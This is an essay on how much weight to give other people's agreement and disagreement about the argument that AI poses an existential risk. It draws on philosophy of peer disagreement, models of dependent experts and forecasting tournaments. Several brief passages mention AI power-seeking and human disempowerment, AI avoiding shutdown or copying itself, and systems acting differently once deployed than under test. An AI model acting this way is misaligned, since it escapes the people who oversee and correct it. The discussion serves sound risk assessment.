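Trusting people who agree with you on one subject can also shape your opinions on others. In the models in *Epistemic Factionalization* (2020), people trust those who share their beliefs, and as a result their opinions on unrelated subjects become strongly correlated, even without a common ideology or economic interest. This kind of trust might contribute, alongside logical links between beliefs, to the clusters of opinion that Field found among AI experts.

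These results all come from very simple models. Real researchers exchange reasons, and can think better of a critic who finds a real flaw. The simulations show that people who care only about the truth could divide into camps if they judge each other by how much they agree, but not that people who study AI risk have done so.

### Assessing people apart from the dispute

Some philosophers would prevent this circularity by requiring you to assess other people independently of the question in dispute. According to Elga, Christensen requires any explanation of why two people disagree to be independent in the same way. Elga's equal weight view has a similar requirement, because you set aside both your own reasoning about the issue and the adviser's.

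You can still take into account the circumstances of a disagreement, such as how much coffee each of you has drunk. If your friend can't think straight in hot weather and the two of you disagree on a hot day, you might be 80% confident that the mistake is hers. But you can't count the steps of your own argument as circumstances, because the requirement would then exclude nothing. So a reader could discount a critic of the AI risk argument for having read only a summary of it, but not just for rejecting step 4 when she accepts it.

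Elga compares people who ignore the requirement with someone who tests her colour vision by looking at a red wall, seeing red, and concluding that her eyes are working. She could repeat this with a hundred walls and learn nothing about her eyesight, even if it were perfect, because she would only be comparing it with itself.

The joint update meets the requirement in one way. The reader who was 99% sure of the argument concluded that a colleague who rejected it had only an 18% chance of being skilled, but his rejection still lowered her confidence by as much as a rejection from someone with a 50% chance should. The 18% applies only to what he says about other things. But Elga would also require her to base her 99% on how often someone like her is right in such circumstances, not just on how sure she feels.

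One objection is that the requirement excludes good evidence. If someone denies that 1 + 1 = 2, you can doubt his arithmetic without checking his exam results. Elga accepts that you might not count him as a peer, because a sum that simple is connected to all your reasoning, and there may be no fact about what you would think of him without it. Some mistakes about AI risk are nearly as plain. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of Carlsmith's six steps and gets a figure higher than at least one of them has made a mistake, and endorsers and sceptics can agree on that. The reader can think less of that person's judgement without assuming anything about how dangerous AI is.

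A supporter of the correct-response view could press the objection further. If a reader has judged the argument correctly, then those who reject it are mistaken, and it seems odd that she must ignore this. Elga answers as he does about the racegoers, who can't learn which of them is the better judge just by comparing verdicts. That is convincing as long as verdicts are all she has, but less so when she can point to a particular bad inference in a critic's case that he can't defend.

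The opposite worry is that the requirement leaves too little basis for judging the other person. Elga gives the example of someone who knows Jennifer Lopez both from meeting her and from the tabloids. He can say what he would think of her if he set aside the tabloids, but not if he set aside his belief that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on that belief. Elga says the same about Ann and Beth, the two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. Ann can't set aside every moral question on which they differ and still have a definite opinion of Beth's moral judgement. She might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but her moral views also bear on whether mathematical ability makes for good moral judgement.

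In many disputes about AI risk, a sceptic may trust people who have built AI systems for decades, while an endorser may discount that experience. Once they set aside everything they disagree about, including what counts as relevant experience, they may have no settled view of each other's skill. Elga accepts that the equal weight view gives no definite answer in such cases. This means people don't have to suspend judgement about everything controversial, but it doesn't tell a reader how much weight to give a sceptic's opinion.

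An endorser can better assess the judgement of people who disagree with her about only one step. Elga points out that even people in the same camp don't agree about everything. She may know a researcher who shares her views on how training works and what AI systems will be able to do, but who thinks that people will correct any failure in time. They agree on enough for her to assess his judgement, so his disagreement about step 5 should lower her confidence in that step a good deal.

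### Independent evidence of skill

Hahn and colleagues distinguish between judging a source by how plausible its reports are and judging it by whether they turned out to be true. A manufacturer can use the second method on a pregnancy test by comparing its results with later pregnancies before selling it. This method isn't circular, but it works only for outcomes that recur and that someone can observe. It doesn't work for a question about a single event, such as whether Oswald murdered Kennedy, and an AI catastrophe would also be a single event.

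Evidence of forecasting skill therefore has to come from other questions. Forecasting tournaments score people on questions that resolve within months or years, such as how well AI systems will do on a particular test. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be skilled (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time). Nine correct answers out of ten raise the probability that he is skilled from 50% to about 98%, and eight raise it to 82%. Seven lower it to 33%, because a skilled forecaster would seldom do so badly.

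These figures assume that each question is a separate test of skill, but questions about AI often aren't. Someone who expects rapid progress will do well on a dozen questions about AI performance if progress turns out to be rapid, and badly on all of them if it doesn't. Doing well on all twelve is therefore closer to getting one independent question right than to getting twelve right.

Skill at short-term forecasting may also fail to carry over to judging the argument for AI risk. Suppose a forecaster's record makes it 95% likely that he is skilled at short-term questions, and a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that judging the argument takes the same skill. If it takes a different skill, his record is no evidence of whether he has it, and she gives him a 50% chance of judging the argument well. Overall, that chance is 72.5%, and his acceptance of the argument has a likelihood ratio of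 about 3.8. The ratio would be 7.3 if she were sure that the skill carried over, and 2.3 if he had no record. No number of short-term successes can raise the ratio above about 4 while she thinks the skill has only a 50% chance of carrying over.

A record of predicting how well AI systems will perform bears mainly on step 1. For steps 3 and 4, it would be better to ask people to predict what training will do to a system's behaviour, and compare their answers with the results of experiments. For step 5, they could predict whether companies and governments will fix particular failures within a year, though these failures would be far smaller than the one in the argument.

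A reader could also test people's judgement directly by asking them to assess old arguments whose flaws have since been found, on subjects they don't already know. Her own view of AI wouldn't affect the scores. The test would show whether people notice bad inferences, but it would show little about how well they estimate the likelihood of a step when nobody can check the answer.

Good track records can mislead a whole community if people act on them too soon. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated scientists who estimated how often a coin lands heads, using their own tosses and their colleagues' opinions. Everyone could see everyone else's complete record of predictions and consulted the colleagues with the best records. On average, they ended up less accurate than scientists who relied only on their own tosses. A short record depends heavily on luck, so the early leaders were often wrong,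 and the others moved towards their opinions. Once everyone thought alike, the records no longer showed who was better. The scientists did much better if they waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone, and slightly better if half of them chose their advisers at random.

People who forecast AI risk can't wait for 50 catastrophes. Huang's result is a reason not to defer heavily to a few people because of one or two famous predictions, whether of rapid progress or of a disappointment. A reader with no better evidence could assume that everyone has the same moderate level of skill, and keep that assumption whatever they conclude about the argument. In simulations by Merdes and colleagues, a listener whose trust stayed fixed judged claims about as accurately as one who revised theirs after every report.

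## How much one more agreeing person counts

Even if everyone judges arguments equally well, the reader shouldn't give everyone's agreement equal weight. If ten people accept the argument for AI risk but nine of them are only repeating the tenth, she has learned the result of one judgement. Most people who accept the argument are only partly independent, so she needs to know how much evidence each one adds to the opinions she has already heard.

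### The guru and his followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether she can side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, which makes them exactly as reliable as he is. A rule that gave weight to every reliable person would therefore count each follower. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to argue that a novice who has heard the guru should give the followers no weight.

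Let X and Y be two people who both accept a claim H. The likelihood ratio of their joint acceptance is

If X and Y both accept a claim H about AI risk, their agreement multiplies the odds of H by [P(X accepts | H) / P(X accepts | not H)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, H) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, not H)]. The second ratio is how much Y's agreement counts once we know that X agrees. If it equals 1, Y's agreement adds no evidence.

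The left-hand fraction is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the right-hand fraction is Y's contribution. If Y is a blind follower, Y accepts whatever X accepts, whether or not it is true, so the right-hand fraction is 1 divided by 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves the weight unchanged, and the same would be true with a thousand more blind followers.

Under Goldman's test, once you know that X accepts a claim, Y's agreement is further evidence for it only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false.

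Y can fail the test without being a blind follower. Suppose a columnist repeats a scientist's warnings about AI four times out of five, and mocks them the rest of the time because his editor likes variety. He is just as likely to repeat a false warning as a true one, so the fraction is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is 1, even though he can cite his disagreements as proof that he thinks for himself. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*, and the result is the same if he agrees 40% of the time.

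Y can pass the test in two ways. Y may have reached the claim without going through X, like a second eyewitness or a laboratory that ran its own experiment. Or Y may have heard X's reasons, thought of objections that X never considered, and found that those objections fail. The second way matters more for AI risk, because nearly everyone who accepts the argument learned it from somebody else. Their agreement still counts as evidence as long as they would have been less likely to accept the argument if it were wrong.

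The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, unless there is evidence otherwise, a novice may assume that experts' opinions are independent and go by how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have often learned from the same person. He also thinks a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on each other. He wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

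### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that totally dependent opinions add nothing, and gives a qualified defence of going by how many experts agree. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of this debate, explain his objection with a weather forecast. Suppose a meteorologist predicts a cold day, and you find that several sensible people believe her because they know how often she has been right. They may be good at picking forecasters even if they can't forecast the weather themselves. Coady calls this ability *meta-expertise*, and thinks it can make their agreement evidence even though they take the forecast entirely on trust.

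Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or guessing, and the chance of rain is 50%. If she forecasts rain, the chance rises to 70%. A neighbour who knows nothing about weather believes 80% of good forecasters and 30% of those who guess. If he believes this forecast, the chance of rain rises to 79%.

The neighbour passes Goldman's test, so Goldman's arithmetic holds. Correct forecasts come more often from good forecasters, and he follows good forecasters more often, so he goes along with 62% of the correct forecasts of rain and only 38% of the mistaken ones. Coady's point is still important, because when someone relies on another person's judgment, you need to know how he chose that person before you can tell whether he adds evidence.

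But such followers can add only limited evidence. A thousand neighbours could at most convince you that the forecaster is good, and a good forecaster is right only 90% of the time.

Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds Coady persuasive about climate change. Coady argues that even if most climate scientists had accepted human-caused warming on the word of a few colleagues, a layperson would still have good reason to side with them, because they are well placed to know which colleagues to trust. The argument is weaker for AI risk, because without track records people have to choose whom to trust by other signs of good judgement.

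The philosopher Jennifer Lackey defends dependent opinions on broader grounds. She distinguishes people who rely on a source *autonomously*, by assessing its reliability, watching for reasons to doubt it and comparing what they hear with what they already know, from those who just repeat it. In an example from Alves and Posselt, two food analysts test a pizza for gluten and disagree about the result. A third analyst, who was not there, hears both explanations and sides with the colleague she knows and trusts. She depends on that colleague completely, but her support still adds some evidence because she would have questioned an explanation that clashed with her knowledge of food testing.

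Lackey agrees that someone who merely parrots another person's view adds no evidence. She thinks this is because parroting is irrational, so that person is not the other's peer. On her view, explaining the case doesn't require a special principle about dependence.

### Agreement you could have predicted

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett defends the principle that Lackey rejects. In his first example, you are stuck on a problem in a logic exam, so you peek at the answers of three friends who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the opposite one. You should go with Beth and Chad, unless you saw Chad copy from Beth, in which case their answer counts only once against Anna's.

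Barnett proposes that Chad's opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from Beth's before you saw it. This explains why blind copying is worthless and why Lackey's examples seem to show the opposite. If Chad copies Beth only after deciding that she is reliable, and you didn't know what he would decide, you learn from his answer that he trusts her. If you already knew that he trusted her, you could have predicted his answer, so seeing it adds nothing. You would have had the same reason to believe Beth if Chad had been ill and missed the exam.

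Suppose instead that Chad checks what he copies. Beth is right five times out of six. Chad always agrees with her when she is right, and when she is wrong, he has a 50% chance of finding and correcting the mistake. His agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that their answer is correct from 83% to 91%. If he had solved the problem independently and was as accurate as Beth, his agreement would raise it to 96%.

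In another of Barnett's cases, people judge the sex of chickens. Dawn uses a method based on how a chicken moves its head, and millions of other people use one based on how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. You should be 50% confident in each answer, because anyone who applied the strutting method to that chicken would have said "male".

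This is a good reply to Lackey. The millions are rational, may never have met, and may each have discovered the method alone, yet together they count as one person. So the problem with dependent opinions can't always be that someone is just repeating what others say. The example is also a pure case of the reliability ceiling from the jury theorems, since perfect judges who share one method are only as reliable as that method.

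Unpredictable opinions can be worthless too. Suppose Chad rolls a die, copies Beth unless it shows a six, and writes the opposite of her answer if it does. You can't be sure what he will write, and he is right about 72% of the time, so he looks like a reliable and partly independent source. But if you know Beth's answer, Chad's only tells you whether he rolled a six. (If you had seen only Chad's answer, Beth's would still be worth having, as an original document can be when you have a photocopy.)

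Goldman's test covers all these cases. When someone is certain to agree, both probabilities in the test are 1, and when he rolls a die to decide whether to copy, both are 5/6. So Barnett's condition is sufficient but not necessary for an opinion to be worthless as evidence.

The test should include more than one earlier opinion. For example, Dawn asks three friends who work independently and adopts the majority answer. You can't predict her answer from any one friend's, and she may be more reliable than any of them, but if you already know what all three think, her answer adds no evidence. How much each new endorser of the AI risk argument counts therefore depends on how likely she was to accept it if the claim is true, compared with if it is false, given everything you have already counted. That includes your own verdict if you have judged the argument yourself.

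### When opinions are partly dependent

People can agree often without depending on each other, simply because they are usually right. Two students who are each right five times out of six must agree on at least two-thirds of yes-or-no questions, even if they have never met. A better sign of dependence is that they tend to make the same mistakes. If their teacher explains some topics well and others badly, the whole class will tend to fail on the same problems, and its agreement will be worth less.

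Two people's mistakes can also coincide less often than chance would suggest. Barnett gives the example of two people with complementary skills, who are hardly ever weak in the same area. They rarely agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement deserves more confidence than agreement between two equally reliable people whose mistakes are independent. An engineer who is good at spotting errors about how AI systems learn and a historian who is good at spotting errors about how governments respond to danger might be such a pair, though two engineers probably wouldn't be.

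For numerical estimates there is a formula for the value of a partly dependent group. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the result for *n* equally good experts whose errors all have the same correlation *r* with one another. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The group is worth

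n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent experts. The reason is that averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance of the error (the average of its square) by *n*. If the errors are correlated, averaging cancels only the part that differs from person to person, and the variance of the group's error is [1 + (n − 1) × r] / n times that of one person. The formula gives the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate.

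| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Suppose forecasters predict when AI systems will first be able to run a company unaided, and a typical forecaster is wrong by ten years. If their errors were independent, the average of a hundred forecasts would typically be wrong by one year. If the errors of any two forecasters had a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be wrong by about five and a half years, whether there were a hundred forecasts or a million.

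The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that all experts are equally accurate, that every pair of experts is equally correlated, and that the group has no known tendency to guess too high or too low. Clemen and Winkler think the bell curve is often a reasonable approximation. Equal correlation is less realistic for AI forecasters, who come in clusters, but the formula can still show how much someone from outside a cluster adds. Five people from one circle with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 1.47 independent people. A sixth from the same circle brings the total to 1.5, whereas an equally good outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs brings it to 2.47. Broomell and Budescu report a similar finding by Robin Hogarth, that a new expert who lowers the average correlation in a group can be worth more than a more accurate one.

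It's harder to say how high the correlations are in practice. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Broomell and Budescu take such figures to mean that it often isn't worth consulting many experts. However, these are correlations between forecasts, and the formula uses correlations between errors. Excellent forecasters would agree closely because they were all nearly right, even if their remaining errors were unrelated.

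A low correlation between experts' estimates can also be a bad sign. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available clues and adds some random error. Experts agree less if they weight the clues differently, but also if they are careless. So if AI researchers gave widely scattered estimates, they may have thought independently, or many of them may have picked a number without much thought.

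### Why the formula doesn't apply to verdicts

Treating the endorsers of the AI risk argument as a smaller number of independent people, and multiplying the odds once for each, can greatly overstate the evidence. In the earlier example, with a reliability ceiling of 80% and a judging skill of 0.7, the correlation between two judges being right is only about 0.11. A hundred judges would then count as about 8.5 independent ones. If each of those had a likelihood ratio of 1.63, their unanimous acceptance would have a ratio of about 64, which would take a reader from 10% to 88%. The correct ratio is 4, which takes her to 31%.

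The formula fails because the two models describe different kinds of shared error. In Clemen and Winkler's model, everyone's estimate is off by the same amount, which is usually moderate. In the jury model, one time in five the evidence is misleading, and everyone who reads it correctly reaches the wrong answer. The correlation of 0.11 looks harmless only because judges also make many mistakes of their own, which cancel out as the group grows.

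So the effective number of opinions suits questions such as when AI will reach a certain level of ability, which are relevant to step 1 of Carlsmith's argument. Goldman's test, applied to one person at a time, is better suited to the verdict on the whole argument.

### Three endorsers

Suppose a reader who has not judged the argument herself learns that a famous scientist accepts it. She starts at 10%, and the shared evidence points the right way 80% of the time. She thinks the scientist is equally likely to be a very good judge of such arguments, with a skill of 0.95, or no better than chance. His acceptance raises her estimate to 16%. She then hears from three more people, all invented, and considers each separately.

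Ruth accepts the argument because the scientist does. If she would have followed any famous scientist, her agreement leaves the reader's estimate at 16%. If instead she has read his work on other subjects and can tell good judges from guessers fairly well, trusting 80% of the good judges and 30% of the guessers, her agreement raises the estimate to 20%. Agreement from more people like Ruth can't raise it above 27%, which is what it would be if the reader knew the scientist was a very good judge.

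Martin worked through the six steps himself and has a judging skill of 0.7. His agreement raises the reader's probability to 22%, or to 29% if his skill is 0.95. Hearing of the argument first from the scientist doesn't change this, provided he would have been as ready as anyone else to reject it. Barnett suggests asking how likely Martin was to be convinced if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad, and suggests the same for other cases in which one person has persuaded another. If the scientist is so charismatic that Martin would have said yes either way, Martin's agreement adds no evidence, even though he read the argument carefully.

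Olga's friends and colleagues all accept the argument, and anyone who knew that would have been about 95% sure that she did too. Suppose the chance was 98% if a perfect judge would accept the argument and 92% if not. Her agreement then raises the reader's estimate by less than half a percentage point. If she had rejected the argument, the estimate would have fallen from 16% to 8%, because people in Olga's position rarely break with their friends over a good argument. Similarly, if an academic sceptic's whole department dismisses AI risk, his conversion would be much stronger evidence than his scepticism.

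Olga may still have excellent reasons, and she may have checked the steps as carefully as Martin did. The reader updates only slightly because she can learn little from Olga's verdict, not because she thinks Olga's reasons are weak.

### Whether people notice repeated sources

Real audiences often face the problem of the guru. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues cite a study of 45 blogs that deny climate science. Of these, 80% relied on a single blog about polar bears, whose author had done no original research on the animals. A visitor to several of these blogs might think she had found several independent sources.

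Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people give less weight to agreement that rests on a single source. In one of their four experiments, participants read news articles claiming, for example, that a new tax policy would help the economy. Some people read articles that each cited a different expert, and others read articles that all cited the same one. The two groups became equally confident in the claim, and both were more confident than people who saw no consensus.

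This apparent mistake has two more charitable explanations. The first is that participants may have doubted that the different experts were independent, since economists often use the same data. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, tested this in three experiments. They found the illusion when it was unclear whether the original sources were independent, but participants favoured independent experts when the researchers strongly emphasised their independence. The second explanation, from Coady, is that participants took an expert whom everyone cites to be especially credible, as some of them said in later written answers. That inference can be sensible if journalists choose their experts carefully, though it would seldom make one expert worth as much as several.

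Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, asked 78 American adults to judge 60 real-world claims each, using mock social media posts. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus. On average, they gave slightly more weight to agreement among people with different sources than to agreement based on shared ones, but this difference came from a minority, as only 23% of participants consistently did so. Most participants were not reliably sensitive to whether the sources were independent.

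With more exposure, people seem to give less weight to agreement that comes from a single source. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops, and asked them after every few posts how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every post came from a different news outlet, but for half the participants the outlets all quoted the same expert. After the first four favourable posts, agreement had risen by about the same amount in both groups. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts, but levelled off among those who kept seeing the same one. The data from 132 participants were about 7 times more likely if the groups really diverged than if they didn't. In a second experiment, with 146 people and posts against the crops, the data were about 38 times more likely. Both experiments covered a single topic on which few people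 have strong views, so the result may not hold for one as contentious as AI risk.

Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, found that repetition made statements more believable whether one source or many repeated them, and suggest this is because familiar ideas feel easier to process. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, found in six experiments with 1,197 British participants that people take agreement as a sign of accuracy and competence, but less so when those who agree share a systematic bias. So people can discount agreement that has a common cause when they know about that cause.

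Readers of articles about AI risk are seldom told where the people quoted got their views. An article may quote a scientist, a campaigner and a minister without mentioning that the campaigner and the minister both got their view from the scientist. Until a reader knows where each person's view came from, her impression of how many people agree is a poor guide to how much evidence she has.

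## What happens when many people judge the same argument for AI risk

A few projects have shown many people much the same case for AI risk and recorded what each of them concluded. The best documented one began with a report by Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review a draft and give probabilities for each of the six steps in its argument and for catastrophe by 2070. Twelve reviewers let it publish their answers. Eleven of the reviews were public by October 2022 and the last followed in 2023, so they predate much of the recent progress in AI.

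| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070 | Some of the reviewer's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | More than 77% | Expects society to respond badly, even if safe systems are not very hard to build |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Expects such systems by about 2030, and little success in correcting a serious failure |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Thinks safe systems are hard to build, and that the six steps miss some routes to catastrophe |
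| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Wants more attention to the balance of power between safe and unsafe AI systems |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Thinks biases, as well as costs and benefits, will affect decisions to use AI |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Is somewhat more hopeful about avoiding great damage |
| David Wallace | 2% | Expects slower progress, and thinks people may have to understand an AI's goals in order to build it at all |
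| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Expects early warnings to prevent great damage |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Thinks correction is fairly easy, and that AI with slightly wrong values might not be a catastrophe |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Thinks developers may find it easy to select systems that do not seek power |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Less than 0.001% | Expects human misuse of AI to provide warnings and prompt corrections |
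| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Sees too little argument that AI will seek power, and doubts that humanity would lose it permanently |

Carlsmith's own estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 5% at the time, and he called it highly unstable. Seven reviewers gave lower figures and five gave higher ones. The median is just under 3%, but the mean is about 17% because a few estimates were very high. A journalist could truthfully report either that the typical reviewer thinks catastrophe is very unlikely or that the reviewers' average estimate is one in six.

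Gaps this wide can come from fairly modest disagreements on individual steps. Lifland's figure is about 74 times Garfinkel's because their differences multiply across six steps. They differ by a factor of 5 on step 3 (75% against 15%) and by less than 3 on every other step. Garfinkel was surprised by how small the result of multiplying his own estimates was, and would have guessed a couple of percent.

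Some reviewers thought the list of steps itself pushed estimates down. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland complains that the report is about avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Someone who gives each of six steps towards catastrophe a 70% probability arrives at a 12% risk, but if she instead gave 70% to each of six things that all have to go right, she would arrive at an 88% risk. Every reviewer worked through the same list, so averaging their answers would not remove a bias that came from its structure.

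Two people can give the same overall probability without holding the same opinion, because they may disagree about individual steps of the argument. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at about 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that people would be able to build the relevant systems by 2070, but a 95% chance of great damage if the first three steps held. The engineer's figures for the same two steps were 90% and 10%. If both became certain that people would be able to build the systems by 2070, Wallace's overall estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%.

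### Different skill or different starting points

The reviewers may have differed because some judged the report better than others, or because they brought different beliefs to it.

Suppose the twelve reviewers all started with the same view, so that a perfect judge would give the same answer for each of them. Whether that answer is above or below 5%, at least five of the twelve ended up on the wrong side, so at most 58% were on the right one. Twelve judges with a skill of 0.7 would split at least as evenly as seven to five about 27% of the time, so the reviews are compatible with the skill of 0.7 in the earlier examples, and with a somewhat lower one.

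Kokotajlo's estimated odds of catastrophe are about 460 times Garfinkel's. If both read the report equally well and learned exactly the same thing from it, their odds must have differed by that factor before they read it. The published reviews give only the estimates they made afterward, so nobody can tell how much the report widened or narrowed the gap.

Carlsmith's report concentrates on steps 2 to 5 and has only a few words about step 1, so people's answers to step 1, which ran from 10% to more than 99%, mostly reflect what they already thought about progress in AI. But if everyone took step 1 for granted, Garfinkel's estimate would rise only to 1.4% and Kokotajlo's to 84%, and their odds would still differ by a factor of about 400. Nearly all of their disagreement is therefore about steps 2 to 5, for which they had the same detailed text. It's still possible that neither made a mistake,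 since a person's sense of how well societies handle danger comes from much more than one report.

The twelve estimates were not entirely independent either. One of the arguments in Kokotajlo's review is that pessimists deserve at least a little deference. That may be sensible, but a reader who counts his 65% alongside those pessimists' own estimates counts their opinions twice.

### The superforecasters' version

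Good Judgment, a company that works with *superforecasters* (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions), later asked 21 of them to assess the same report. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The superforecasters first answered alone, then questioned each other's views as a team, and gave their final answers in May 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
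|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to use them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more convincing than Carlsmith, its author, did. Their medians imply a 42% chance that the first three steps are all true, compared with his 21%. But given those three steps, Carlsmith put the chance that the remaining steps are all true at about 25%, while the superforecasters' medians imply 0.5%. A survey that asked only whether they accepted the argument would not have shown where they disagreed with him.

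Step 6 is partly a question of values, since it concerns how bad it would be for humanity to lose power to AI permanently, so a good forecasting record is not much help there. The superforecasters' answers also depended on how they were asked. Their medians for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, well below the 1% they gave overall. Asked separately, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6%, if AI with general human abilities arrives by 2070.

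Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters because he had not found their written arguments persuasive, was unsure how far their skill extended to distant events, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. The last reason is good if he really had expected their answer. He accepts that if higher estimates would have made him more confident, lower ones should make him less so.

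### Months of argument and little convergence

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what happens when people hear replies to their objections, which reviewers of a report may never do. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on particular risks worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. They competed for prizes for good explanations. On questions about the distant future, they earned rewards for predicting other participants' answers, because the outcomes wouldn't be known until 2100.

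According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Four months of structured debate barely changed these estimates. People who predicted other participants' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of risk, but their accuracy shows that they understood the other participants, who may all have been wrong.

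In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a smaller and more intensive attempt in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and 11 concerned people, all experts in the field. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

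At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they had heard during the project.

The organisers looked for the reason. Misunderstanding was not a good explanation, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. (One commenter did find a gap. The concerned group's summary of its own case began with the point that survival needs many things to go right, and the sceptics' summary of that case left it out.)

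Expectations about the next few years also explained little of the gap. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. But the organisers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

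The two groups differed far more about the longer term. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Many of the sceptics therefore doubted that the danger is near, which wouldn't be clear from counting how many people were concerned and how many were sceptical.

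The disagreement reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents.

### What the sceptics said

Some sceptics in the collaboration argued that AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. Compared with the other group, the sceptics thought it less likely that AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and more likely that society would respond adequately to the danger. They said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views, which theory had not done. Many found their own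 estimates worryingly high, though these were far below the other group's.

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the difficulty of giving AI the right goals and its possible incentives to seek power. Some replied that developers would solve such problems as part of their normal work, or would test systems and fix the faults before release. Others said that nobody would choose a training objective that led to such behaviour, or that control does not have to be perfect. One of Carlsmith's reviewers compared a misaligned AI to a hostile great power, which other powers keep in check by competing with it.

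These objections are mainly about steps 3 to 5, and most have obvious replies. For instance, testing before release may fail if a system behaves differently once it is in use. But the people who raised these objections had heard the argument, so a reader can't dismiss them as unfamiliar with it.

Laboratory tests since 2023, such as those with the simulated oversight mechanism, partly meet the sceptics' request for demonstrations, but they are less convincing because the models were told to succeed at all costs.

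### How much the stalemate should count

Suppose a reader is 50% confident that the argument is good, meaning that a perfect judge would accept it. She thinks 80 hours of discussion would shift a group of sceptics substantially half the time if an argument is good and a tenth of the time if it is poor. The sceptics did not shift substantially, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 to 0.9, so her confidence falls to 36%. But the concerned group also listened to the sceptics for eight weeks and did not come round to their view. If that group would have given up a poor argument as readily as the sceptics would have moved towards a good one, its failure to move returns her confidence to 50%.

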